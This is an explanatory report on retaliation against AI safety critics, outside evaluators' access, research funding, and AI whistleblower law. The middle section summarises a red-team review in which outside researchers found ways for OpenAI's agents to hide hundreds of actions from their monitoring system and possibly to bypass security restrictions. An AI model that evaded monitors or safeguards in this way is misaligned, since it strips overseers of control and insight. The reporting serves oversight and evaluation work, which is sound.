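In October 2025, Joshua Achiam criticised OpenAI's subpoenas to non-profit groups. He began by saying that he was speaking "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", according to Fortune (2025). Four months later, OpenAI dissolved his team, made him chief futurist and moved its other members to different roles, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*.

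There is no evidence that this was a punishment. The reorganisation also affected people who had not joined Achiam's protest, and the change came long after it. A new title can be a promotion, an honourable way of removing someone from decisions, or just a new job. To tell which, we would need to know whether Achiam still had staff, a budget and a say in releases, and whether he had wanted the change.

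Restrictions on publishing leave clearer evidence. In 2023 Altman rebuked Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company (Fortune, 2024). The same report describes Miles Brundage, who ran OpenAI's AGI Readiness team and left in October 2024, as another person who had faced problems over research he wanted to publish. OpenAI disbanded his team as he left and moved its staff to other teams. A company may fairly ask to review papers that contain its secrets, but it is punishing dissent if it approves favourable papers and blocks critical ones that carry no greater risk of disclosure.

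The tests for pretext are harder to apply to these measures. A manager who stops inviting someone to a meeting seldom gives a reason that could be checked for consistency, and there is no rule about who should be invited. A team may also lose staff because its project failed. Employees can keep a dated record of the meetings, data and approvals they had before they spoke and what they lost afterwards. Even then, only a comparison with quieter colleagues could show whether the company excluded them for what they said.

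## Outside researchers who depend on funders, access and professional communities

AI companies cannot fire outside researchers or withhold shares from them, but these researchers still need money, access to models and willing collaborators, and whoever provides these can stop without giving a reason. There is plenty of evidence that outside researchers are dependent in these ways, but much less that this dependence has changed what any of them said.

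### Company money in universities

A company that pays for research can influence it without asking for anything. Professors need grants to pay students and buy computing time, and they can usually guess which proposals a technology company would rather not fund. A company can also fund researchers who already agree with it. This doesn't change anyone's opinion, but it lets those researchers hire more people and publish more papers.

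In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) looked for financial ties between 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They relied mainly on what the professors had published about themselves, and left out of each percentage anyone whose ties they could not determine.

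| Professors | Received company grants or awards | Had any financial tie, including past jobs and student funding |
|---|---|---|
| All | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| With a paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have received company grants than AI professors in general, so these figures are not evidence that companies singled out ethicists. The 52 per cent may also be too high. People list awards on their CVs but rarely mention having none, so many of the 118 professors with unknown funding may have received nothing from these companies. If none of them had, the share would be 29 per cent.

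Abdalla and Abdalla compare the technology companies with the tobacco industry, which paid for research that drew attention away from smoking. They admit the analogy is imperfect and that they cannot prove the companies intend to influence anyone. They think the money distorts research regardless of intent, but their survey only counts professors' ties to the companies and does not examine whether the professors changed their topics or opinions after receiving the money.

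Later studies are larger. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues, 2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. Public bodies and non-profits funded about half of the papers published between 2018 and 2022. Of the industry-funded papers from those years, 12 per cent were very highly cited, compared with 2 per cent of papers that acknowledged no funding. This may be because companies bought attention for their favoured topics, or because they picked strong researchers and gave them more computing power.

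In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) looked at authors' employers instead of grants and found that 27.65 per cent of papers on language processing had at least one author with an industry affiliation. Gnewuch and Ruas's lower figure measures funding, so the two are not directly comparable.

The best evidence that company money is associated with different research topics comes from research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It found that 49 per cent had an author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but readers could identify such a tie from only 20 per cent of the papers. Ties were unusually common in papers on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in papers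 on how the platforms work.

That pattern would suit the companies, since it puts more attention on users than on products. But Bak-Coleman and his colleagues could not tell whether the ties had changed researchers' priorities or the companies had chosen people who already preferred those topics. (Two of the four also disclose that they belong to a university centre that has received money from Microsoft.) AI companies have similar advantages because they control much of the data and money that researchers need. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), an earlier article by several of the same people, describes this combination.

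Undisclosed ties also cause disputes in AI policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises an article that called for basing regulation on scientific evidence, because five of its seventeen authors did not disclose their affiliations with for-profit companies. One was a vice-president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI start-ups. Readers should have known this, but the omission does not make the article's argument wrong.

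Researchers with company ties sometimes challenge companies. Percy Liang, a Stanford professor who co-founded the start-up Together AI, helped write a 2024 proposal that criticised the leading developers for deterring independent tests of their models. One example cannot show that company money has no effect. But showing that it changes people's opinions would require comparing the same people's opinions before and after they took the money, and none of these studies did that.

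### Philanthropic money in AI safety

Many safety organisations get most of their money from donations. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free model access and computing credits. Redwood Research has received much of its money from Coefficient Giving, a foundation known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025. The foundation mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research, so an organisation that loses its support may struggle to replace the money.

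The donors have ties to AI companies too. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another major AI safety donor, both invested in Anthropic in 2021. Moskovitz has since reportedly moved his stake into a non-profit vehicle. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. A non-profit can therefore refuse Anthropic's money and still depend on people who want Anthropic to succeed.

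Foundations affect which topics researchers study, because they choose which projects to fund. Whether they also change researchers' opinions is unknown, and nobody seems to have surveyed safety researchers' funding the way Abdalla and Abdalla surveyed professors'. Someone already worried about catastrophic risk is more likely to apply to a foundation that shares the worry, so agreement between researchers and their funders is weak evidence that the funding changed the researchers' opinions.

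The best argument for philanthropy is that donors can pay for criticism that no company would fund. The donor Jaan Tallinn signed the 2023 letter asking developers to pause for six months, even though he had invested in one of them. But donors may be less receptive to criticism of their own priorities.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A third-party evaluator may need a company's unreleased models and internal records, conversations with its staff, and permission to publish. The company can refuse any of these next time, or invite an evaluator that is easier to deal with. An evaluator that hopes to return therefore has a reason to phrase a finding gently or accept a redaction it dislikes, even if nobody has threatened it.

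In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to attack the system that monitors the company's AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and they used company devices that never left the premises.

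METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI said it had fixed the problems that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let the company redact sensitive information from that summary. METR said OpenAI did redact some findings, according to the Wall Street Journal investigation in Hindustan Times. The evaluators could not independently disclose what was redacted. OpenAI may have removed only details that would help an attacker, but readers cannot check this.

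METR had obtained better terms earlier in the year, including from OpenAI, when it assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) said that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A statement like this lets a company keep information secret while telling the public whether the missing information affects the conclusions. The summer's terms were worse, though METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

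Even without redactions, readers have to take a lot on trust. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic asked for no specific redactions that METR needed to comment on, but the risk report relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that outsiders could not see. METR tried to mark the places where this evidence informed its conclusions.

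### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR staff what it calls employee-like access. Six of them received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in a few categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may tell the public what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the removal.

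This corrects the worst feature of the OpenAI pilot, because an unjustified redaction would embarrass Anthropic. But so far only METR has these terms. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier, including the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish.

The exception for model architecture could matter a great deal. Anthropic tells its staff not to share architectures with METR because it thinks this information is especially likely to leak. The dispute at OpenAI centred on architectures that make a model's reasoning harder for people to read. If Anthropic adopted such a design, METR might notice that the model had become harder to monitor but be unable to find out or explain why.

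Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirements better than the operational one, because its six staff work in Anthropic's offices with Anthropic's computers.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently inside the largest banks. Those inspectors have legal powers, which METR's staff lack, and a bank cannot remove them. Even so, when David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision in 2009, he found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks.

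Still, access has made some criticism possible. METR and Redwood announced flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system that no outsider could have found, even though the company had helped them get access. Companies also have a reason to tolerate such findings, because praise from an evaluator that never criticises anyone isn't credible. That reason is weaker when the public cannot see what the evaluator left out.

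If outside researchers refused all restricted access, many safety claims would probably have no outside check. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) read ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim. He classified the papers alone and the sample is very small, but his upper estimate for the share of papers with such a check is only about 28 per cent.

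An evaluator also depends on employees being willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three researchers after an inquiry that examined their contacts with an outside safety expert. Whatever the company's real reason was, the dismissals may have made employees less willing to talk.

### A safe harbour for independent testers

Researchers can also test released models without an invitation, as ordinary customers, but they depend on the company not closing their accounts. Most companies' terms of service forbid customers from eliciting dangerous or abusive material, even though a researcher may need to do this to show that a safeguard fails.

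Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its model could produce near copies of frames from films. He had been working with Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the AI industry. Southen later joined 22 other people in writing Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues' *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), which asks AI companies to make two promises to researchers acting in good faith:

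- a legal safe harbour, under which the company will not sue researchers who follow its policy for disclosing vulnerabilities;
- a technical safe harbour, under which it will not suspend their accounts for the research, or will at least give reasons and hear an appeal.

Longpre and colleagues say that fear of suspension leads researchers to study tamer problems, delay publication or share findings only with friends. They also report a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants get into its researcher access programme. They based these observations on informal conversations among themselves and with colleagues, so the paper shows that some researchers were afraid but not how many.

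The main objection to a safe harbour is that criminals can call themselves researchers. A company that spots someone asking for help with a weapon cannot wait for peer review before closing the account. Longpre and colleagues would let trusted universities and non-profits vouch for researchers, and would protect only research that follows agreed rules. This largely answers the objection, but independent testers like Southen would still need to find an institution to vouch for them, so the appeals process is more useful to them.

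The EU's code of practice contains the closest thing to a safe harbour that the leading companies have since accepted. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing a model and publishing the results. In return, evaluators must avoid disrupting the service, leave confidential user data alone and follow the company's disclosure procedure, among other conditions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have made this promise, but Meta has not.

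The promise covers evaluators who are given access by a company to monitor a model after release, so the company still has considerable control over who qualifies. OpenAI and Anthropic also still run programmes for selected outside researchers, and *After the Award* (2026) cites both programmes. Some invitations come with new restrictions. In 2025 OpenAI offered rewards to people who could defeat its safeguards against biological misuse, but required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

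HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting schemes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Adoption is voluntary. None of the leading developers appears to have promised both protections to every good-faith researcher.

### Pressure within AI safety circles

Many people who work on AI safety know each other from the online forum LessWrong and move between the same few companies, non-profits and grant programmes. In 2025, forum users debated whether safety researchers at AI companies should publicly support a ban on developing superintelligence.

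Those in favour argued that politicians look to these researchers for signs of danger and are reassured when they hear none. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind disagreed because they thought a ban was politically unrealistic, and that calling for one would either go unnoticed or reduce a person's influence inside the company. Companies usually let employees give interviews only if they trust them to avoid damaging headlines, so a researcher who called the whole industry reckless on a podcast might not get permission again.

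One advocate of speaking out replied that a company with such a rule was using its safety researchers to look responsible, and that the researchers would do better to resign and explain why. Researchers who stayed quiet to protect their influence at work could therefore lose respect on the forum.

Several employees of AI companies nonetheless disagreed with the proposal in public. One at OpenAI opposed any pause on AI but supported banning dangerous superintelligence in advance. Those who replied mostly argued with their reasons. An Anthropic employee who worked on making its models more capable thought a worldwide moratorium of a few decades would be much better than carrying on as now, but would probably have preferred a controlled slowdown. The same employee said that expressing such views inside the company carried little social penalty. The debate shows that people can disagree there,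 but those who most feared disapproval presumably did not post.

More serious claims come from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who studied existential risk at Oxford and Cambridge and in 2021 published a paper criticising the dominant approach in their field. The effective altruism movement supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety, and Cremer wrote on its forum, a sister site of LessWrong, that the two had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish. She said some senior scholars had tried to stop them, fearing that criticism of leading figures would cost people grants from Open Philanthropy and similar funders.

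She added that they did not know whether this fear was justified. Her account is therefore good evidence that people worried about funding, but much weaker evidence that funders punished critics. The worry could have kept people quiet even if it was mistaken.

LessWrong lost a major funder in 2024, when Moskovitz and Tuna stopped supporting several areas, including the work of the non-profit that runs the forum. The non-profit's head, Oliver Habryka, attributed this largely to concern for their reputations. Moskovitz said he wanted to fund fewer areas, partly because each one gave critics something else to attack. An organisation that depends on a donor concerned about reputation has a reason to avoid controversy, though neither man described the cut as punishment for a particular opinion.

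### University departments and open-source groups

Tenured professors are hard to fire, but they still depend on their colleagues to referee papers, recommend students and award grants. Researchers without tenure also need those colleagues' help to get a job. Some of those colleagues have interests of their own. Bak-Coleman's team identified 80 academics who had edited papers in their sample and found that about 34 per cent had recent ties to a social media company, compared with 21 per cent of authors. Of the papers handled by editors with ties, 11 per cent were by the editor's recent co-authors. The team found no such cases among papers handled by the other editors.

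An editor like this could make it harder for a critic of the companies to publish. But the study covers only published papers, so it cannot show whether the editors rejected critical ones more often. AI research also relies more on conferences, where several reviewers normally judge a submission without knowing who wrote it. This makes it harder for them to punish a particular person, but they can still reject a paper because its opinion is unpopular.

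Contributors to open-source projects can leave more easily. If they fall out with a project's leaders, the licence usually lets them copy the code and continue on their own. Many are volunteers with jobs elsewhere. Yannic Kilcher, who made GPT-4chan, stayed in the field despite a hostile open letter. But contributors who leave still need computers to train a large model. The students who replicated GPT-2 against OpenAI's wishes used free computing from Google, and they might have had more trouble finding a sponsor if Google had objected too.

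People in open-source groups can also face pressure to be less cautious. A contributor who argues for withholding a model is challenging what many others joined to do. An academic who calls the same model harmless will seem unremarkable in some departments and irresponsible in others. Because what counts as dissent varies between communities, counting the arguments in each isn't enough to rank them by tolerance.

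### Legal pressure on outside critics

Companies can also put legal pressure on critics who receive nothing from them. In 2025 OpenAI used its lawsuit with Elon Musk to subpoena at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. A subpoena is a demand for documents or testimony that a court can enforce, and lawyers can send one to people who are not parties to the case. The recipients included the Future of Life Institute; Encode, which campaigns for AI laws; and the Midas Project, a very small group that monitors AI companies.

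OpenAI asked about more than the groups' links with Musk. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said OpenAI demanded his private communications about SB 53, the California bill that later required large developers to publish safety frameworks. A sheriff's deputy delivered the papers to his home while he was having dinner. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted records of his group's conversations with journalists, congressional offices and former employees about the company's restructuring.

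Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as a normal part of litigation. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's effort to stop the restructuring, and Kwon said this raised fair questions about who was funding Encode and whether it was working with Musk. Encode and the Midas Project denied receiving money from Musk. The Future of Life Institute had received money from him years earlier, so the question about funding had some basis in its case.

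Kwon's account explains the questions about Musk better than it explains the demand for messages about a state safety bill. But lawyers often ask for more than they need, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied after Encode refused to hand over its communications. The demands are well documented, but OpenAI's motive is disputed. It may have wanted to frighten its critics, or it may have made a broad request and lost interest.

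Answering a subpoena costs money, whatever the motive behind it. OpenAI can easily afford its own legal fees, but a group with one or two staff may have to stop its other work to respond. Johnston also said that insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of its dispute with OpenAI.

In 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative campaigned for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Its founder, Karl Koch, said in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that one company had responded with a cease-and-desist letter, a demand to stop that often threatens a lawsuit. Koch said the group had offered to help the company before and after the campaign began, and was comfortable with its legal position.

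The Information also reported the letter, but neither outlet named the company. Koch told Transformer he was withholding the name because he was still trying to work with the company privately. The public therefore has only Koch's side and cannot tell whether the company had a reasonable complaint, for example about how the campaign had approached its staff.

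## What the law protects when the broken promise was voluntary

Most whistleblower laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, so an employee who is dismissed for reporting that her company broke a voluntary promise may have no grounds to sue.

This gap is more serious because most American employees work "at will". Their employer may dismiss them at any time, for almost any reason or none, unless a statute, contract or court-made rule forbids that reason. A dismissed critic therefore has to show that the company broke such a rule, not just that it was unfair. The constitutional right to free speech doesn't help her against a private employer, because it restrains only the government.

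No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. Congress has instead protected particular groups, such as railway workers and food company employees. Courts in many states also forbid dismissals that violate a clearly established public policy, but employees can seldom predict whether a judge will think their disclosure is protected.

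*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose own tests show that a new model can carry out cyberattacks that cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure from rivals, the company releases the model with safeguards its staff think are easy to bypass, and publicly misstates the test results. An employee reports this confidentially to a government agency, and the company fires her. Bullock and Arnold think it highly uncertain that the company broke any law, so they doubt that she would have legal recourse.

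A false statement about a voluntary promise can be illegal even if breaking the promise is not. A company that claims to have run a test it skipped may be deceiving its customers. If it is publicly traded, it may also be misleading investors. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* points out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act can protect employees of listed companies who report securities fraud. Anthropic's staff probably gained this protection when the company listed in November 2026. But an employee would need to reasonably believe that the company had misled investors about something important to them, which is hard to claim about a vague promise to take safety seriously.

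### California's two laws

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code is the most important older protection for staff at the leading AI companies, most of which are based there. It covers employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are revealing a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. They can report the violation to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct it, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5*.

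According to Tofigh Law, an employee who wins a lawsuit can recover damages and may also recover her legal fees, but the statute does not protect the disclosure of trade secrets. The employer also faces a civil penalty, which Shouse Law Group puts at up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, a negligible amount for a large AI company.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, added protections for employees of developers of the most advanced models. An employee may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's transparency rules, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could, in one of several specified ways, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than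 $1 billion of damage. If the company retaliates, the employee can sue, ask a court for an injunction, and recover legal fees.

These protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this limit to late amendments. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities would probably qualify, but an engineer who works on pretraining, as Jacob Coxon did, might not.

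The provision of SB 53 that helps whistleblowers most may be the requirement that large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, follow their own published frameworks, even though it doesn't mention whistleblowers. Developers face penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. If a framework promises a test before every release, a company that skips the test now violates state law as well as its own commitment.

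An employee can then use section 1102.5, which protects reports of any state-law violation, whatever her job. SB 53's narrow definition of a covered employee therefore matters less when she reports a broken framework than when she reports other dangers. This follows from the wording of the two laws, though a court might read them differently. Sayidali and colleagues write that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only when the risk is catastrophic, but they leave out its protection for people who report violations of SB 53 itself.

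The duty to comply with a published framework doesn't cover promises made outside it. The 2026 White House accord, for example, is still only a promise unless a company copies the terms into its framework. A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons. The duty also gives companies a reason to write vaguer promises, which are harder to break.

SB 53 would only partly help the employee in Bullock and Arnold's example. The damage they imagine is far below $1 billion, so she would need reason to believe that the attacks could seriously hurt more than 50 people, or that the company had broken its framework.

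### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025 with senators from both parties. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job, who report violations of federal law connected with AI or security weaknesses that might let someone steal advanced AI technology. It would also protect them if they report a company's failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law forbids the danger.

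The protection would cover reports to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. An employee who faced retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. After 180 days without a final decision, she could sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and damages that included her legal costs. No contract could remove these rights, so agreements like those OpenAI once used for departing staff could not block a protected report.

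Some states already protect employees who report dangers even when no law has been broken. Sayidali and colleagues name only New York, but LawAI describes a similar rule that covers all employees in Illinois. Grassley's bill would extend similar protection to AI workers in every state, including California.

AIWI supports the bill but wants Congress to strengthen it. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis written for the group, objects most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond". An employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could call almost any response appropriate, however superficial. The analysis recommends deleting the phrase, which would leave the standard that has protected federal employees for decades.

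They also criticise the bill for covering only breaches of federal law. An employee who reported a breach of the framework that SB 53 required would have no federal protection unless the breach also involved a substantial danger or broke a federal rule. Outside evaluators may also lack protection, because the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower. METR's staff at Anthropic work for METR, so the bill might not stop Anthropic from punishing them for what they reported.

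The remedy is also weaker for people who receive much of their pay in shares. Suppose an employee earns a salary of $300,000 and loses $2 million of unvested shares when the company dismisses her. After a year out of work, double back pay on her salary is $600,000. Gitau and colleagues say that courts have not settled whether whistleblowers can recover unvested shares. They want the bill to cover such shares explicitly and to forbid threats to an employee's immigration status.

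### Europe and Britain

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026. It covers employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through their work. They can report to the company or to a public authority. According to Transformer, a secure tool for reporting AI concerns opened in November 2025.

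Under the directive, a person can also go public, but normally only after reporting to an authority and waiting up to three months (six in some cases) without seeing appropriate action. She can go public at once if she reasonably believes that the breach poses an imminent or obvious danger to the public, that the authority would probably fail to deal with it, or that reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation. If her employer then punishes her, it has to prove that it did so for another reason. Each country sets its own remedies for retaliation.

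The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A company that breaks its own framework does not automatically break the Act, but a skipped test may be good evidence of a breach. A whistleblower needs only reasonable grounds to believe that what she reports is true and falls within the directive.

Transformer suggests that many of the directive's protections still apply in the United Kingdom, but British workers rely on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. It lets them report a danger to health or safety without showing that anyone broke the law. They can go to a journalist only under strict conditions. Among other things, they must not be acting for personal gain and usually need a good reason for not relying on their employer or a regulator.

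### One skipped test

Suppose a researcher at a large developer in San Francisco tests models for dangerous biological knowledge. The company's published framework promises this test before every release, but it releases a model without it. She tells a journalist, and the company finds out and fires her.

She has reported a violation of state law, but not to anyone listed in either California statute. Bullock and Arnold point out that Grassley's bill wouldn't help her either. She could argue that her dismissal violated public policy, but she wouldn't be certain to win. The company could sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement or, if she revealed valuable technical details, for disclosing trade secrets.

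If she tells a regulator, her position is much better. The table shows how each law would treat her, assuming for the last two that she works in Europe or Britain.

| Law | She tells a journalist | She tells a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| California section 1102.5 | Not protected | Protected, because breaking the framework violates SB 53 |
| California SB 53 | Not protected | Protected if she goes to the attorney general or a federal authority |
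| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Not protected | Protected if she reasonably believes the company broke federal law or responded badly to a substantial and specific danger |
| EU directive | Protected if an authority has failed to act, or in urgent and some other cases | Protected if she has reasonable grounds to think the company breached the AI Act |
| UK law | Protected only under strict conditions | Protected if the regulator is one the government has designated for the subject and she reasonably believes her report is substantially true |

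An employee's protection can also depend on which regulator she tells. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) explains that developers must report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services, so an employee might take her complaint there too. Section 1102.5 would protect her because the office is a government agency, but the office is not on SB 53's list of recipients for such complaints.

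Suppose the company had promised the test only in a blog post. Skipping it would not violate SB 53, so section 1102.5 would protect a report to the attorney general only if she reasonably believed the company had broken some other law, perhaps by lying to customers. SB 53 would protect her only if the missing test pointed to a catastrophic danger. Grassley's bill would help most in this case, because she could report a serious danger without having to find an illegal act or predict 50 casualties.

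Winning in court also takes a long time. The company might say it dismissed her for mishandling confidential information, as OpenAI said of the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026. Under Grassley's bill, she would only have to show that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation whenever an employer punished someone within 90 days of a report, unless the employer could prove otherwise.

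### What the companies' own policies promise

Companies can promise more protection than the law requires. The Future of Life Institute surveyed several of them about their whistleblowing policies before Anthropic decided to publish its own. Z.ai declined to answer the whistleblowing questions. The table gives the other four companies' answers, which the institute did not verify.

| Question | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | xAI |
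|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the policy public? | Yes | Code of conduct public, other policies internal | No | No |
| Does it cover breaches of the company's safety framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it cover misleading statements about AI? | Not selected | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it allow anonymous reports? | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, but it specifies no technical protection |
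| Does it set out a procedure for investigating retaliation? | Not selected | Yes | Yes | No |

The policies differ most on whether they cover reports that a company broke its own safety framework. xAI said its policy covered only violations of laws and regulations, so an employee who reported a broken promise would have had no more protection from the policy than from an ordinary whistleblower law. The other three policies covered such reports even before California made it illegal for a large developer to break its framework.

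All four companies said the staff who handle complaints could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without permission. That may not work in practice at OpenAI, where Transformer reports that complaints go through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company if the employee sued. None of the four said that its policy set out specific remedies for retaliation, such as compensation or reinstatement.

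OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also said they fully protected disclosures to outsiders when internal channels failed. The survey question listed journalists, campaign groups and regulators as examples. But OpenAI noted that its policy specifically protects disclosures to agencies that enforce laws or regulations. An employee who read only OpenAI's answer, without the note, might think she could safely talk to a reporter, but she would have little reason to think so after reading the note.

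AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels* examines what seven frontier developers had published about these channels, and reports wide differences in what the policies cover, how they protect employees and how independent the reviews are. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, wants companies to publish how often employees use the channels and what happens afterwards. In December 2025, Transformer reported that OpenAI had made no such commitment and that Anthropic was about to publish its policy.

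A company's policy against retaliation is another voluntary commitment, and an at-will employee may be unable to enforce it. SB 53 has made some of these promises compulsory for large developers. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that employers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, give directors and officers quarterly summaries, and remind employees of their rights each year. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticises much of SB 53 but welcomes the internal channel and the duty to tell employees about their rights.

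### Trade secrets, security and the case for going public

The main objection to wider protection is that employees could give away valuable secrets and call it whistleblowing. LawAI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could hire a rival's employee and obtain the rival's model weights or research methods. A public warning about a dangerous ability could also help someone copy it. Transformer reports that executives also worry that companies would become impossible to manage if staff could disclose whatever they liked.

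Lawmakers can address most of these concerns by limiting who may receive a report. A regulator can examine a safety test without revealing it to competitors or criminals. Bullock and Arnold also argue that such protections place little burden on companies, because they don't delay products or require any particular safety measures. A company only has to avoid punishing people who make lawful reports.

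Since 2016, federal law has protected people from liability for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. Grassley's bill does not extend it, and protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure. A company could therefore argue that an employee who revealed a trade secret while reporting a legal but dangerous release had acted unlawfully and lost the bill's protection. Congress could prevent that argument by extending the immunity to every report the bill covers.

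The requirement of a "substantial and specific" danger excludes most far-fetched predictions, which critics may also fear employees will report as emergencies. It may exclude too much, because some risks that worry AI researchers are hard to specify before they happen. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, told Transformer that a law framed around public health might not clearly cover risks such as AI persuasion.

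Whether the law should protect disclosures to the public is a harder question. Gitau and colleagues would protect them when reporting to the company or the authorities has failed or would be pointless, or when a danger is serious and imminent. This rule, which resembles the EU's, would protect an employee whose regulator ignored her, but the researcher in San Francisco who went straight to a journalist about a skipped test would have to show that one of those conditions applied. A company could reasonably object that nobody can make public information secret again if the employee was wrong. The disagreement is partly about how much to trust regulators, and a rule that lets employees go public only as a last resort gives regulators a strong reason to act on reports.

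### Congress in December 2026

Senator Chuck Grassley's bill has attracted wide support but has not become law. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from his office, lists a letter from 22 groups to the Senate committee responsible for the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed almost identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential.

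In late September, Grassley tried to pass his original bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that avoids a full vote, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). A single senator can block such a request, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill*, which covers a different measure. Grassley's attempt failed, and his bill was still pending in November.

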